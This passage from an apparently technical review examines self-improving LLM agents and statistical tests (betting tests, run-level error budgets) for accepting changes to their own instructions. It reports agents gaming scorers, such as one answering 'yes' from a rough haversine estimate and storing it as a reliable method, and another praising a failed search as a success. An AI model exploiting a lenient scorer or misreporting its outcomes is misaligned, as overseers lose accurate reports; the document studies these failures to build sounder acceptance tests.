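The skills that carried over worst contained details of past tasks written as permanent rules. Piao and colleagues therefore designed a method, Generalizable Skill Optimization, that stores only a guide to writing skills, covering steps such as how to read a task, choose tools and check the result. For each new task, the model reads the guide together with the task's own files and documentation, writes a skill for that task alone, and discards the skill afterwards. This way, a column name from one spreadsheet can't become a rule for the next, and the model decides for each task whether to create a summary file.

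The guide itself still changes with experience. When a task fails, the model traces the failure to one part of the guide and rewrites that part. If the new version repairs $R$ validation tasks and breaks $B$, the method keeps it only if

$$R - 2B > 0.$$

This method had the best test score on all six benchmarks, by margins from 4.3 points on HealthBench to 22.5 on SWE-bench. But the comparison is not like for like. At test time the agent also checks its own output and may retry a task once, which the other methods do not allow. On SWE-bench, the best of those methods solved 25% of the tasks. An agent that solves 25%, notices every failure and has an independent second try would solve

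$$1 - 0.75^2 \approx 44\%,$$

and the new method solved 47.5%. Real retries usually help less, because an agent tends to repeat its mistakes and does not notice all of them. Still, the retry might explain a good part of the margin.

The SciVisAgentBench result is particularly hard to attribute to learning, because a better guide should help on the tasks that shaped it. The method scored five points below the no-skill agent on the training tasks but almost twelve above it on the test tasks. Piao and colleagues accept that their results support the method as a whole and do not show which part causes the gain. Running the original human-written guide with the same retry but no learning would separate the effect of learning from that of the retry.

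### Learning from failures alone

An agent facing unfamiliar work may have only failures to learn from. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them*, tested what an agent can learn from failures alone. For each language model, they picked tasks that the model had failed in all three attempts. The agent worked through these tasks and could update its rules only after a failure, without seeing the score or the right answer.

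Zhao and colleagues studied SkillOpt and two other systems. ReasoningBank stores lessons as short notes and retrieves the relevant ones for each task, and Evo-Harness turns lessons into guidance on planning, tool use and recovery from errors. The tasks included simulated household chores, customer service, online shopping and work on websites. After each update, the agent retried the task it had failed. The researchers also periodically froze its rules and tested it on new tasks.

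The agents fixed some of their failures, but the fixes rarely helped on other tasks. On the website tasks, 3.5% to 15.4% of second tries succeeded, while most set-ups finished at or below their starting score on unseen tasks. On a discussion forum, one small model went from solving seven of 27 unseen tasks (about 26%) to two (about 7%). Some set-ups did improve, including one model with SkillOpt that rose from 21.6 to 32.2 points on shopping tasks. Extending the household series to 800 tasks did not produce lasting gains.

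Some of the repairs may be due to luck. An agent that solves a task one time in ten will still fail it four times in a row about 66% of the time, since $0.9^4 \approx 0.66$. Such a task can qualify for the experiment, and the agent can then fail it again on the first try and solve it on the second without any help from the new rule. Recovery rates of a few per cent are therefore weak evidence that the agent learned anything.

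Part of the problem is the lessons themselves. Human annotators compared the agents' stored lessons with the attempts that produced them. Depending on the set-up, between a fifth and a third of updates lost a condition or became more certain than the evidence justified. For example, an agent on the shopping site had to go back to the search page before starting a new search. It first described this correctly, but then stored a rule that it must always go back when on a results page. If it followed that rule literally, it would never open a product. The rule is too broad in the same way as "always create a summary file".

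In another case, an agent had to look at a statue under a desk lamp. It searched ten drawers, found the statue on the first shelf, left it there and ran out of steps. In the note it stored, the agent praised the exhaustive search as a success.

When Zhao and colleagues kept only lessons that people had verified, the agents recovered slightly more of the failed tasks in all five set-ups they examined. On unseen tasks, however, four of the five still did no better than an agent with no lessons. The correct lessons were often about particular steps of particular tasks, and an agent gains nothing from such a lesson if the same situation never comes up again.

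Agents that learned only from successes improved more on unseen tasks than agents that learned from failures, even when the agents learning from failures saw the official feedback or could re-enter the failed task and explore. This makes sense, because a success shows a whole sequence of actions that worked, while a failure may rule out one course of action and leave hundreds of others open. However, the comparison is weakened because the successes came from tasks the model could already solve reliably, so the two groups learned from different tasks as well as different outcomes.

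### Task order and early luck

In normal use, an agent keeps learning as it works instead of having its rules frozen before each test, so every task both tries out old rules and contributes to new ones. Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) studied ReasoningBank and a similar system, Agent Workflow Memory, under these conditions in *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*. They ran each experiment three times and varied the order of the tasks.

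On WebArena, a benchmark of 812 website tasks, an agent with no memory solved 54.8%. With ReasoningBank and the benchmark's usual task order, it solved 56.3%, a gain of 1.5 points. The three runs varied too much for this gain to be statistically significant ($p = 0.23$), and it was still not significant with six runs ($p = 0.07$). When Ye and colleagues shuffled the tasks, the score with ReasoningBank fell to about 50%, 4.5 points below the agent with no memory.

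The usual order runs roughly from easy to hard. The agent without memory solved about 75% of the first tasks, but its success rate fell below 40% after task 150. An agent that starts with easy tasks succeeds early, so its first notes are more likely to describe something that works. With shuffled tasks, more of the early notes come from failures, which the results of Zhao and colleagues suggest are poor material for notes. This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because shuffling did not hurt ReasoningBank on VisualWebArena, a related benchmark with images.

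The notes also made results less predictable. Across two systems and twelve groups of tasks, the variation between runs increased in 17 of 24 comparisons. If memory made no difference, we would expect about 12 increases, and 17 or more would occur only about 3% of the time. But that 3% assumes the comparisons are independent, and they are not, because both systems share the same baseline runs. With two other language models, Ye and colleagues found increases for ReasoningBank in 7 of 12 and 5 of 12 comparisons, which is about what chance would produce.

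In one of the map tasks, the agent stored a rule that had succeeded by luck. The map website sometimes failed to load a route, and the agent then used the haversine formula to calculate the shortest distance over the Earth's surface, multiplied it by 1.3 and guessed a driving speed. When asked whether someone could drive from Pittsburgh's airport to a university in the city within an hour, it answered yes. The scoring rule accepted answers containing "yes", so the agent received full marks and stored the method as a reliable fallback. The earlier this note appeared in a run, the more often the agent later retrieved it.

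Suppose such a shortcut works on 30% of map tasks, and staying with the website works on 60%. In one run, the shortcut happens to succeed the first time, so the agent stores it, uses it on the next twenty map tasks, and can expect to solve six of them. In another run, the first attempt fails, so the agent stays with the website and can expect to solve twelve. WebArena has 109 map tasks, so luck on the first attempt changes the expected score on them by more than five percentage points.

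An agent can also learn a false lesson from a scoring error. One agent was asked how much a customer had spent on a certain day and correctly answered "$0.00", but the scorer accepted only "0" and marked it wrong. The agent concluded that it had missed something and stored advice to look for other accounts and guest purchases. When Ye and colleagues supplied the scoring criteria, error messages from the websites and clearer instructions on what to store, ReasoningBank's score rose from 49.8% to 52.7% in one of the shuffled orders, which was still lower than with no memory.

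### Gains on unseen groups

Feng, Wang and Sun (2026), in *A Wrong Turn Does Not Ruin the Journey*, report more encouraging results. Their method, SkillPivot, starts from an existing set of skills and looks for the step where a failed attempt went wrong. It scores each step by whether the tool call worked, whether the result came closer to the known correct answer, and whether the action differed from earlier ones. A stronger language model then takes over from that step and tries to finish the task. If it succeeds, SkillPivot compares the two endings and proposes a small change to the skill. Another model call reviews the change before SkillPivot adopts it.

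Feng and colleagues divided ToolQA, a benchmark of questions that require tools, into six groups of 238 tasks. The skills were updated using one group after another, and the agent attempted all six groups after each update. The average score rose from 53.18% with the original skills to 59.36% after the last update. By then the skills had been updated using every group, so the 6.2-point gain was measured on groups already used for training.

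Some of the intermediate results test the agent on groups it had not yet learned from. After it learned from the first group, for example, five such groups remained. There are fifteen of these results, and in each the agent did better than with the original skills. The gains range from about 0.1 to 4.9 points and average about 2.1, roughly a third of the headline figure. The smallest are well within the variation between runs, but gains in all fifteen are hard to dismiss, even though the results overlap.

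The last group shows that a gain can disappear. Its score rose from 54.6% to 58.9% after the skills had learned from three other groups, then fell to 54.8% after they had learned from all five other groups. It rose to 59.6% once the skills had learned from the group itself. Later changes apparently undid whatever had helped at the halfway point, and a test on past groups alone would not have shown this.

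SkillPivot's advantages may explain why it does better than most of the methods Piao and colleagues tested. It compares a success and a failure that begin the same way, so the lesson can focus on the point where they diverge. In a comparison of ways to write the updates, reflecting on the whole failed attempt left the agent worse off than with its original skills. But SkillPivot also uses correct answers and a stronger model, and an agent working alone often has neither. These results are better evidence that an agent can learn transferable rules from good supervision than that it can find them by itself.

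### What fresh cases can and cannot detect

A held-out test estimates a rule's gain only in the environment that supplied the test cases. A large enough test will expose a rule that fit the original cases only by chance. The test becomes less reliable if the agent tries many rules on the same held-out cases, because some useless rules will then pass by luck.

A test can show that a rule is too broad only if it includes *boundary cases*, which resemble the source cases but to which the rule should not apply. If a fraction $q$ of tasks are boundary cases, a random test of $n$ tasks contains none with probability $(1-q)^n$. For example, if a rule requires a summary file for every task but one task in twenty needs none, a random test of 40 tasks misses all such tasks about 13% of the time. If only one in a hundred needs none, the test misses them all about 67% of the time. An agent that writes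 its own test tasks may miss boundary cases even more often, since it can overlook the same cases it overlooked when it wrote the rule.

Finding a boundary case may not be enough either. If a rule fixes eight of forty test tasks and breaks two, the score rises by 15 percentage points, and an agent that looks only at the total will keep the rule unchanged. Counting fixes and breakages separately, as Piao and colleagues do for edits to their guide, at least shows the agent that the rule needs a narrower scope.

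A proxy rule can pass any number of fresh cases if the proxy holds in all of them. If the agent that trusts files with "final" in their names is tested on held-out files from the same careful employee, its rule will work on those too, and the rule's retention will be close to zero, as it would be for a sound rule. Dividing the cases at random puts that employee's files in both halves, while dividing them by department could reveal the problem. Two of the benchmarks in the study by Piao and colleagues tested rules on different software projects and medical specialties, so they had some chance of catching rules tied to one project or specialty. A test on a new spreadsheet with the same operations is less likely to catch a proxy rule.

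However the cases are split, testing a rule on held-out cases cannot show that it fits the scorer rather than the task if the same scorer marks both parts. An agent that estimates driving times with the haversine formula, which ignores roads, would keep earning marks on new yes-or-no questions about journeys, whether or not it had found a route. A larger test of this kind would estimate the score more precisely but would not reduce the scorer's bias.

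## Acceptance tests for an agent that tests many changes

A useless rule has only a small chance of passing a good test on fresh cases, but an agent that tests hundreds of changes and keeps every rule that passes will probably accumulate some useless ones. The acceptance criterion therefore has to limit errors over the whole run, and several groups worked out ways to do this in 2025 and 2026.

### Keeping whatever scores higher

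Most self-improving agents keep a candidate if it scores higher than the incumbent on a set of test cases. Suppose a change has no effect on quality but alters the agent's wording, so results vary a little. On most cases the candidate and the incumbent both succeed or both fail, and these cases do not affect which one scores higher. Say they disagree on ten cases. Each disagreement is then like a coin toss, and the candidate scores higher if it wins at least six:

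$$P(\text{accept}) = \frac{1}{2}\left(1-\frac{\binom{10}{5}}{2^{10}}\right) = \frac{1}{2}\left(1-\frac{252}{1024}\right)\approx 0.38.$$

If the agent tries twenty such changes, it will accept about 7.5 of them on average. If we treat the trials as independent, the chance that it accepts none is less than one in ten thousand.

The agent will also overestimate the changes it accepts. Every accepted change won by at least two cases, although its true gain is zero. The error grows if the agent picks the best of several candidates. If eight useless candidates have ten disagreements each, there is a 36% chance that at least one wins eight or more. This effect is called the *optimizer's curse*. *SAGE* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) identifies it as one of two weaknesses in the usual rule. The other is that a total score hides cases that the change broke.

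In *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, Gao, Qi and Cui (2026) ran a self-improving agent on question-answering and programming benchmarks. When the agent kept any change that scored higher, about 46% of the changes it accepted were not true improvements.

### How reused cases leak into the agent

The calculation for twenty changes treated the trials as independent. But an agent usually tests every candidate on the same cases and uses the results to decide what to propose next. Later candidates then depend on the test cases, and this dependence can mislead the agent far more than luck alone.

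Suppose an agent that knows nothing about a subject takes a test of 100 yes-or-no questions. It fills in many answer sheets at random and learns only whether each one scored above 50. After roughly 106 sheets, about 49 will have scored above 50, with an average of about 54 correct answers. The agent then answers each question the way most of those 49 sheets did. It can expect about 73 correct answers on this test, but only about 50 on a test of 100 new questions.

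An agent that keeps the edits that scored higher, and builds new edits on them, unintentionally does something similar, except that it selects instructions rather than answers. The example also shows that hiding the exact scores isn't enough to prevent this, since the agent learned only a yes or no for each sheet.

Statisticians call this *adaptive data analysis*. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues studied it in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) and *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015). Their remedy is to limit how much each answer reveals about any single test case. In one of their procedures, Thresholdout, the analyst can query the held-out cases but not see them. If the training and held-out results roughly match, the procedure returns the training result, so the analyst learns very little about the held-out cases. If the two differ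 by more than a threshold, it returns the held-out result with random noise added. After a fixed number of these noisy answers, it stops answering.

*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) separates three causes of false acceptance: picking the best of several candidates, testing over many rounds, and adapting candidates to earlier results on the same cases. Standard corrections for multiple tests account for the first two but not for adaptation, because they assume that nobody used the test cases to choose which candidates to test.

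### A bet on each disagreement

An agent can make each test stricter by counting wins and losses separately. Wang and colleagues compare the candidate and the incumbent on the same cases and calculate how often fair coin flips would produce a record at least as good as the candidate's. The chance is 36% for five wins and three losses, which fails, and 0.4% for eight wins and no losses, which passes. Their method can also give losses more weight. If a loss counts double, for example, the agent must show that the candidate wins more than two thirds of the cases where the two differ, and eight straight wins are then only just enough at the 5% level.

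Wang and colleagues replaced SkillOpt's usual acceptance rule with this test on five benchmarks, using four language models. In 19 of the 20 combinations, accepted edits broke a smaller share of the cases that the agent could already solve. The final score was higher in all 20, so the reduction in broken cases can't be explained only by the agent accepting fewer edits.

This kind of test requires the number of cases to be fixed in advance. If the agent checks the result after every case and stops as soon as it looks significant, a candidate gets many chances to pass by luck, and the test's real error rate rises above 5%. Waiting for all the cases avoids this but wastes evaluations on candidates that are clearly better or worse.

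*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) addresses this with a betting game. The tester starts with a wealth of 1 and runs the candidate and the incumbent on the same cases, ignoring cases where they agree. At each disagreement, the tester bets half the current wealth that the candidate will win, so a win multiplies the wealth by 1.5 and a loss halves it. The agent accepts the candidate as soon as the wealth reaches 20, and rejects it if the cases run out first.

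If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, it wins each disagreement with probability at most one half. In the fair case, the expected multiplier is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 1.5 + \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 0.5 = 1,$$

so the tester's wealth does not grow on average. *Ville's inequality* then bounds the chance that the wealth ever reaches a high value:

$$P(\text{wealth ever reaches } 1/\alpha) \le \alpha.$$

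Suppose the tester stops when its wealth reaches 20, which happens with probability $p$. The expected wealth at the end is at least $20p$. In a fair game, no stopping strategy can raise the expected wealth above the starting value of 1, so $p$ is at most 1/20. If the candidate is worse than the incumbent, the game is unfavourable and the bound still holds. The agent can therefore check the wealth after every case without raising its error rate above 5%.

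A candidate needs eight straight wins to be accepted, since $1.5^7 \approx 17.1$ and $1.5^8 \approx 25.6$. With one loss, it needs ten wins. Five wins and three losses leave the wealth at about 0.95, slightly below its starting value.

The size of the bet determines which improvements the test can detect. A candidate that wins 60% of the disagreements is a real improvement, but at this bet size the wealth tends to shrink unless the candidate wins more than about 63%, because one loss more than cancels one win. A candidate that wins 70% would typically need around 40 disagreements to pass. Smaller bets can detect weaker improvements but take longer to confirm strong ones.

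ZayxShawn tested this on small Qwen2.5 language models that solved school mathematics problems and edited their own instructions. The agents used the same 40 test cases throughout, and a separate set of 120 cases measured the effect of each accepted edit. In the main experiment, with five random seeds, the starting instructions contained a harmful line, so removing it was a large real improvement. When the 1.5-billion-parameter model kept every edit that scored higher, it accepted 3.4 edits per run, of which 42% showed no improvement on the separate cases. PACE accepted only the removal of the harmful line. Both methods ended with the same gain of 57 percentage points, but PACE used about 18% fewer evaluations because it could stop early.

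In another experiment, run with three seeds, there was no large improvement to find and the agent's answers varied randomly. Keeping whatever scored higher meant accepting 13 to 21 edits per run, and 72% to 100% of these were false acceptances. The smallest model lost about five points. PACE accepted fewer than one edit per run.

These results show clearly that keeping every higher score is a bad rule, but they are weaker evidence for betting in particular. A paired test with a fixed number of cases did as well in the main experiment, where the real improvement was so large that almost any test would have found it. When ZayxShawn made the harmful line milder, so that removing it was worth about 18 points, PACE gained 14 points on average.

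The guarantee also covers only one candidate at a time. If an agent tests 100 useless candidates at the 5% level, it may accept up to five on average. And the bets are fair only if nothing about these cases favours the candidate. An editor that has seen case 7 fail might write its answer into the agent's instructions, and the candidate would win that case without being better in general. ZayxShawn acknowledges both limits and treats the effect of reusing the cases as a question for experiments.

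### An error budget for the whole run

Wu and colleagues extend the guarantee to the whole run, in the framework that they call Statistical Gödel Machines and first published in October 2025. Let $U(s)$ be the true average score of an agent $s$ on a declared distribution of cases. Before test $k$, the system fixes an incumbent $s_k$ and a candidate $c_k$, and nothing may change either of them during the test. Let $H_k$ be the event that the candidate is no better, so $U(c_k) \le U(s_k)$, and let $A_k$ be the event that the agent accepts it. Everything known before the test is the history $\mathcal{G}_k$. The bound needs two conditions:

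- If the candidate is no better, the chance of accepting it, given the history, is at most $\alpha_k$.
- The system chooses each $\alpha_k$ before its test, and all of them together add up to no more than $\delta$.

The chance of even one false acceptance in the whole run is then at most $\delta$.

The proof is short. A false acceptance at test $k$ is the event $H_k \cap A_k$. Once the system has fixed both agents, it is already a fact whether the candidate is better, even though nobody knows which way. The first condition therefore gives

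$$P(H_k \cap A_k) = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}_{H_k} P(A_k \mid \mathcal{G}_k)\big] \le \mathbb{E}[\mathbf{1}_{H_k}\alpha_k] \le \mathbb{E}[\alpha_k],$$

where $\mathbf{1}_{H_k}$ is 1 if the candidate is no better and 0 otherwise. The chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their chances, so

$$P\Big(\bigcup_{k} (H_k \cap A_k)\Big) \le \sum_k \mathbb{E}[\alpha_k] = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_k \alpha_k\Big] \le \delta.$$

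The tests don't have to be independent, and the agent may use everything it has learned to choose the next candidate. But it needs valid evidence for each test, which normally means new cases.

An agent that does not know how many tests it will run can use the budget

$$\alpha_k = \frac{0.05}{k(k+1)} = 0.05\left(\frac{1}{k}-\frac{1}{k+1}\right).$$

When we add these up, everything cancels except the first term, so the total never exceeds 0.05. With probability at least 95%, every change the agent accepts is a true improvement, and the agent's true score never falls during the run. This guarantee is much weaker than Schmidhuber's requirement, which also compares a change with everything the agent might find by searching further. It also doesn't ensure progress, since an agent that rejects every change satisfies the bound.

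The drawback is that later candidates need stronger evidence. With a betting test, the agent accepts a candidate when the wealth reaches $1/\alpha_k = 20k(k+1)$. This threshold is 40 for the first test, 2,200 for the tenth and 202,000 for the hundredth. Reaching these thresholds with PACE's bets takes 10, 19 and 31 straight wins. The required number of wins grows slowly because the wealth compounds, so an obvious improvement can still pass late in a run.

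A small improvement is much harder to confirm. Wu and colleagues calculated how often a test would accept a candidate that wins 55% of its comparisons when the agent can make at most 512. Their test accepts it 29% of the time at the ordinary 5% level, but only 4.6% of the time at the level for the tenth test. Even the best possible test would accept it at most 14.6% of the time at that level, so the agent would need more cases.

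Failed tests also use up the budget. An agent should therefore screen candidates on development cases first, which doesn't use the budget, and formally test only the promising ones. It also must not reset the count when it restarts. Wu and colleagues prove that if each test can supply only limited evidence, an agent with a finite budget will almost certainly accept only finitely many changes, however long it runs.

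Wu and colleagues present this as a combination of established methods. In *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, Philip Thomas, Georgios Theocharous and Mohammad Ghavamzadeh (2015) had already required a statistical lower bound on a new policy's performance before adopting it, and had covered repeated updates. Jean Feng, Scott Emerson and Noah Simon (2021) studied how a regulator could approve successive updates to medical prediction software. A regulator might approve any update that is not much worse than the version before it. Twenty such updates that each lose half a percentage point would leave the software ten points worse, even though every approval looked reasonable. Feng and colleagues call this gradual deterioration *bio-creep*, and also describe how the ability to approve good updates declines as the error allowance runs out.

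### Using the same cases within a budget

Few agents have a supply of new cases for every test. Wu and colleagues offer a partial solution, in which the system keeps one fixed pool of cases and draws a new random sample from it, with replacement, after it has finalised each candidate. The test is valid even if the agent has seen some of the cases before, because nobody could know in advance which cases the sample would contain.

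But the certificate then covers only the score on that pool. The agent that took a majority vote of random answer sheets would score about 73 on its 100 questions. A certificate of improvement on those questions would be correct, but it would be no evidence that the agent had improved on other questions.

Sun and colleagues aim for a guarantee about new cases while using the same test set in every round. Their system returns only the decision to accept or reject, so the agent can adapt to the test set only through its history of decisions. For each possible history, the next candidate is fixed without any further information from the test set. The system therefore divides the error budget among all the histories that could have occurred. If the agent tests one candidate per round, the level in round $t$ after $p$ acceptances is

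$$\delta_{t,p} = \frac{0.05}{t(t+1)\,(p+1)(p+2)\binom{t-1}{p}},$$

where the binomial coefficient counts the ways in which the $p$ acceptances could have fallen among the earlier rounds.

The agent can reuse the same cases, but a candidate then needs stronger evidence to be accepted. In the tenth round, after three acceptances, the significance level is about 0.00000027, so a candidate would need 22 straight wins to pass an ordinary coin-toss test. With new cases and Wu and colleagues' budget, it would need 12 in the tenth test.

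The acceptance rule from Sun and colleagues is practical when test cases are plentiful. They ran 200 rounds on a task of predicting forest types, with test sets of 2,000 or 10,000 examples and up to eight candidates per round. Their rule produced no false acceptances, compared with up to 20.7% for other rules, and its final performance was within 0.04 percentage points of the best alternative. An agent tested on long programming tasks will rarely have thousands of test cases.

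### What the budget achieved in experiments

Wu and colleagues tested their method on a problem small enough that they knew the true effect of every change. A program calculates 36 integrals numerically, and its only setting is the number of intervals it uses. A task counts as solved if the error is below a chosen tolerance. Each proposal moves the setting up or down, and the acceptance rule uses only a random sample of tasks. They did 2,000 runs of 40 proposals at each tolerance. "Screening only" accepts any candidate that does better on eight sampled tasks. "Separate tests" adds a betting test at the 5% level for each candidate, and "run-level budget" uses the decreasing levels.

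| Tolerance | Acceptance rule | Runs with a false acceptance | Tasks solved at the end | Comparisons per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | Screening only | 76.5% | 75.8% | 320 |
| 0.001 | Separate tests | 0% | 77.7% | 2,634 |
| 0.001 | Run-level budget | 0% | 77.7% | 2,848 |
| 0.001 | Reject everything | 0% | 47.2% | 0 |
| 0.0001 | Screening only | 0% | 61.0% | 320 |
| 0.0001 | Separate tests | 0% | 61.0% | 859 |
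| 0.0001 | Run-level budget | 0% | 61.0% | 1,021 |
| 0.0001 | Reject everything | 0% | 33.3% | 0 |

At the looser tolerance, screening alone made at least one false acceptance in about three quarters of the runs, but it ended within two points of the stricter rules and used about a ninth as many comparisons as the run-level budget. At the tighter tolerance, it made no errors. The run-level budget was no better than separate tests at either tolerance, and it needed more comparisons.

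In a simulation that included many changes with no effect, the agent falsely accepted at least one change in about 0.2% of runs with the run-level budget, compared with 3% to 4% with separate tests. Nearly all the errors the budget prevented involved changes that had no effect rather than harmful ones. The budget also made the agent miss real improvements. In a setting where even the best changes were small, the agent accepted an average of 0.32 good changes per run with the budget and 1.30 with separate tests. Its total gain was about a quarter as large with the budget.

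Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much harm a useless change does. A single useless instruction hardly matters on its own, but it matters more if each instruction slows the agent down, or if a later change relies on an earlier one that never worked.

Wu and colleagues also tried the method on a real learning system, an image classifier trained on 100 ImageNet categories. In each round, they continued training three copies with different learning rates and chose the one that did best on development images as the candidate. A formal test then compared the candidate with the incumbent on 25,000 random draws from a separate pool. In the first round, only the candidate was right on 3,941 draws and only the incumbent was right on 954, so the system accepted the candidate. Accuracy on separate audit images rose from 65.4% to 77.4%.

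The second candidate, trained from the first, scored 0.4 points higher on the development images. An agent that kept whichever candidate scored higher would have accepted it. The formal test found 401 wins and 405 losses, so the system rejected the candidate. The audit later showed a difference of only 0.04 points, so the agent lost almost nothing by rejecting it.

This run shows that the procedure works from start to finish, but two decisions are too few to estimate how often it makes mistakes. A separate test at the 5% level would also have rejected the second candidate. The evidence was also unusually quick to gather, since each formal test took about half a minute of computation after hours of training. By comparison, the Darwin Gödel Machine tested even its strongest agents on at most two hundred tasks.

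### Improvements that the tests miss

When test cases are scarce, a strict acceptance rule can reject most of the good changes. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured this in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*. An agent's *harness* is the software, instructions and tools around its language model.

Their rule checks separately for repairs and for damage. Let $Z$ be the share of the agent's attempts that fail. Let $L$ be the amount that the repaired failures add to the average score, and let $\delta$ be the largest average change the rule allows on tasks that the agent already solves. The total gain is then at least

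$$L - (1-Z)\delta.$$

For example, suppose the agent fails 40% of tasks and the rule allows an average change of five points on the tasks the agent solves. Those tasks could lower the overall score by up to three points, so the repairs must add more than three points, plus a margin for measurement error. This requirement is safe but pessimistic, because it counts the whole allowed change as a loss even when the candidate has broken nothing. Cai and colleagues show that the rule therefore stops accepting improvements once the agent is good enough. A revised rule that estimates the actual losses can accept improvements beyond that point.

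Cai and colleagues generated 288 changes for agents that wrote data-analysis code, and tested each on 48 validation tasks. Only two passed the acceptance rule, but on separate audit tasks, between 26% and 39% met the target for improvement, depending on how the agent had generated them. The audit figures are rough, since each rests on three runs per task, but further runs of one rejected change showed that it raised the audit score by at least 5.6 points, at 95% confidence. Its validation result had also looked good, but 48 tasks were too few to rule out luck.

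The problem gets worse as the agent improves, because the remaining gains get smaller. Cai and colleagues prove that if the agent's distance from a perfect score halves, the minimum number of evaluations needed for a reliable decision at least doubles in the worst case.

An agent can accept more good changes if it tolerates a few bad ones. Gao and colleagues limit the expected share of bad changes among those accepted, instead of the chance of accepting any. Their level for round $t$ is

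$$\alpha_t = \min\{\alpha_{\max},\ \rho_t B_t (R_{t-1}+1)\},$$

where $B_t$ is the remaining error budget, $\rho_t$ is the fraction of it the agent spends on this round, and $R_{t-1}$ is the number of changes accepted so far. After nine acceptances, the same spending buys a level ten times as lenient, because one mistake would then be only one in ten. A language model decides how much to spend on each candidate. Poor forecasts waste some of the budget but do not break the guarantee, since the model makes them before the test.

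In the experiments where keeping every higher score led to 46% false acceptances, this method reduced the figure to 2.8% and had the best average final score. However, it relies on the user to supply a bound on the bias from reusing test cases, and does not check that bound. Its guarantee also counts bad changes without regard to how bad they are. If the user also tolerates small losses, an agent could in principle deteriorate a little at a time, as Feng, Emerson and Simon warned.

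An acceptance test can be too slow to use. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) extends Wu and colleagues' method in a larger system called SEA. SEA divides the budget so that the levels fall more slowly over a long run, and it corrects for the possibility that an accepted change affects which situations the agent meets later. The parts rest on published theorems, but Sengupta acknowledges that nobody has proved the combination safe. In live runs on 52 software bugs with two strong language models, the full system fixed four or five more than a control version. But those runs provide no evidence about the test for harness changes, which Sengupta left out because it took too long.

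### A gain on one distribution and one scorer

All these guarantees concern the average score that a declared scorer gives on a declared distribution of cases. They also assume that the agent can't rewrite the scorer or the record of its error budget. If the scorer measures the wrong thing, a stricter test makes the agent more certain of a mistaken conclusion.

*The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (2026) describes agents that flag cases in a credit pipeline and adapt when the meaning of a rule changes. One version responded to visible failures, which were mostly false alarms. In one setting, its false-alarm rate looked perfect, but it missed an average of 79.7% of the cases it should have flagged. Across the experiments, it accepted 309 changes that increased the true error. Another version, whose acceptance test measured both false alarms and missed cases, accepted 144 changes, none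 of which increased the true error. If the test had counted only false alarms, the agent could have passed it by flagging fewer cases.

A proxy rule can pass even when the scorer is correct. If every test case comes from the one careful employee, the rule that trusts documents with "final" in their names may well win thirty disagreements in a row. That would bring PACE's wealth to about 190,000, far above the threshold for the tenth test in a run-level budget. The certificate would be correct, because the rule does improve the agent's work on that employee's documents.

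The test has shown a gain in only one environment, but an invariant rule needs a gain in every environment of $E$. Mixing cases from several departments helps only a little, because the certificate covers only the average gain, so gains elsewhere can outweigh a large loss in one department or on a few boundary cases. To find a loss in one department, the agent has to test that department separately, so it must first suspect that departments matter.

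## Short descriptions and limited capacity as evidence of generality

An agent can examine a rule's wording as well as its results. Suppose two rules for editing spreadsheets succeed on the same twenty tasks, but one takes a single line and the other fills a page with column names, file sizes and exceptions. Most people would trust the shorter rule more, because a single line is too short to hold the incidental details of twenty tasks.

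The usual argument for preferring short rules is that there are fewer of them. A worthless rule that is right half the time has only about one chance in a million of succeeding on all twenty tasks. If the agent's language allows only a thousand short rules, the chance that any worthless one succeeds on all twenty is less than one in a thousand, but if it allows a billion long rules, about 950 worthless ones will.

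*Why prefer short hypotheses?*, a page of university lecture notes, raises a mathematically correct objection to this argument. There are many ways to define a small set of hypotheses, for example all decision trees that have a prime number of nodes and use only attributes beginning with "Z". If a tree from that set fits the data, the fit is just as unlikely to be a coincidence as it would be for a short tree.

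### A bound from counting

Let $\mathcal{M}$ be a finite set of descriptions that someone fixed before looking at the $n$ test cases, and let each description $m$ pick out one rule. Each case gives a loss between 0 and 1, such as 1 for a failure and 0 for a success. $R(m)$ is the rule's true average loss on cases of this kind, and $\hat{R}(m)$ is its average on the test cases. For a single rule, *Hoeffding's inequality* limits the chance of a misleading measurement:

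$$P\big(|\hat{R}(m) - R(m)| > \varepsilon\big) \le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$

The chance that this happens for at least one rule in $\mathcal{M}$ is at most the sum of the separate chances, $2|\mathcal{M}|e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. If we set this sum equal to $\delta$ and solve for $\varepsilon$, we find that with probability at least $1-\delta$, every rule in $\mathcal{M}$ satisfies

$$|\hat{R}(m) - R(m)| \le \sqrt{\frac{\log(2|\mathcal{M}|/\delta)}{2n}},$$

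where the logarithm is natural.

Take rules of ten words from a vocabulary of 1,000 words, so that $|\mathcal{M}| = 10^{30}$. With 5,000 test cases and $\delta = 0.05$, the largest gap is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln 40 + 30\ln 10}{10{,}000}} \approx 0.085,$$

or 8.5 percentage points. For a single rule fixed in advance it would be 1.9 points, and for rules of 300 words it would be 46. With the 40 test tasks that Piao and colleagues had for most benchmarks, even the ten-word bound is 95 points, which is useless.

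The bound covers all the rules in $\mathcal{M}$ at once, so it holds however the agent chose among them, even if it consulted the same test cases hundreds of times. Length matters only because there are few short descriptions. Any other small set of rules would work as well if it was fixed before the agent consulted the test cases.

*An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024) describes a refinement in which each rule has its own bound. The descriptions must form a *prefix-free* code, meaning that no description is the beginning of another. A rule whose description takes $L$ bits can then have the share $2^{-L}$ of the error allowance, because in such a code these shares never add up to more than 1. Its bound is

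$$\sqrt{\frac{L\ln 2 + \ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

With 1,000 test cases, the bound is about 9 points for a 20-bit rule and about 27 points for a 200-bit rule.

Neither version implies that short rules are good. The rule "delete every file" is short, and its measured loss will be close to its true loss because both are very high. A short description makes a good measured score easier to believe, but the agent still has to find a rule that scores well.

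### Why old benchmarks still work

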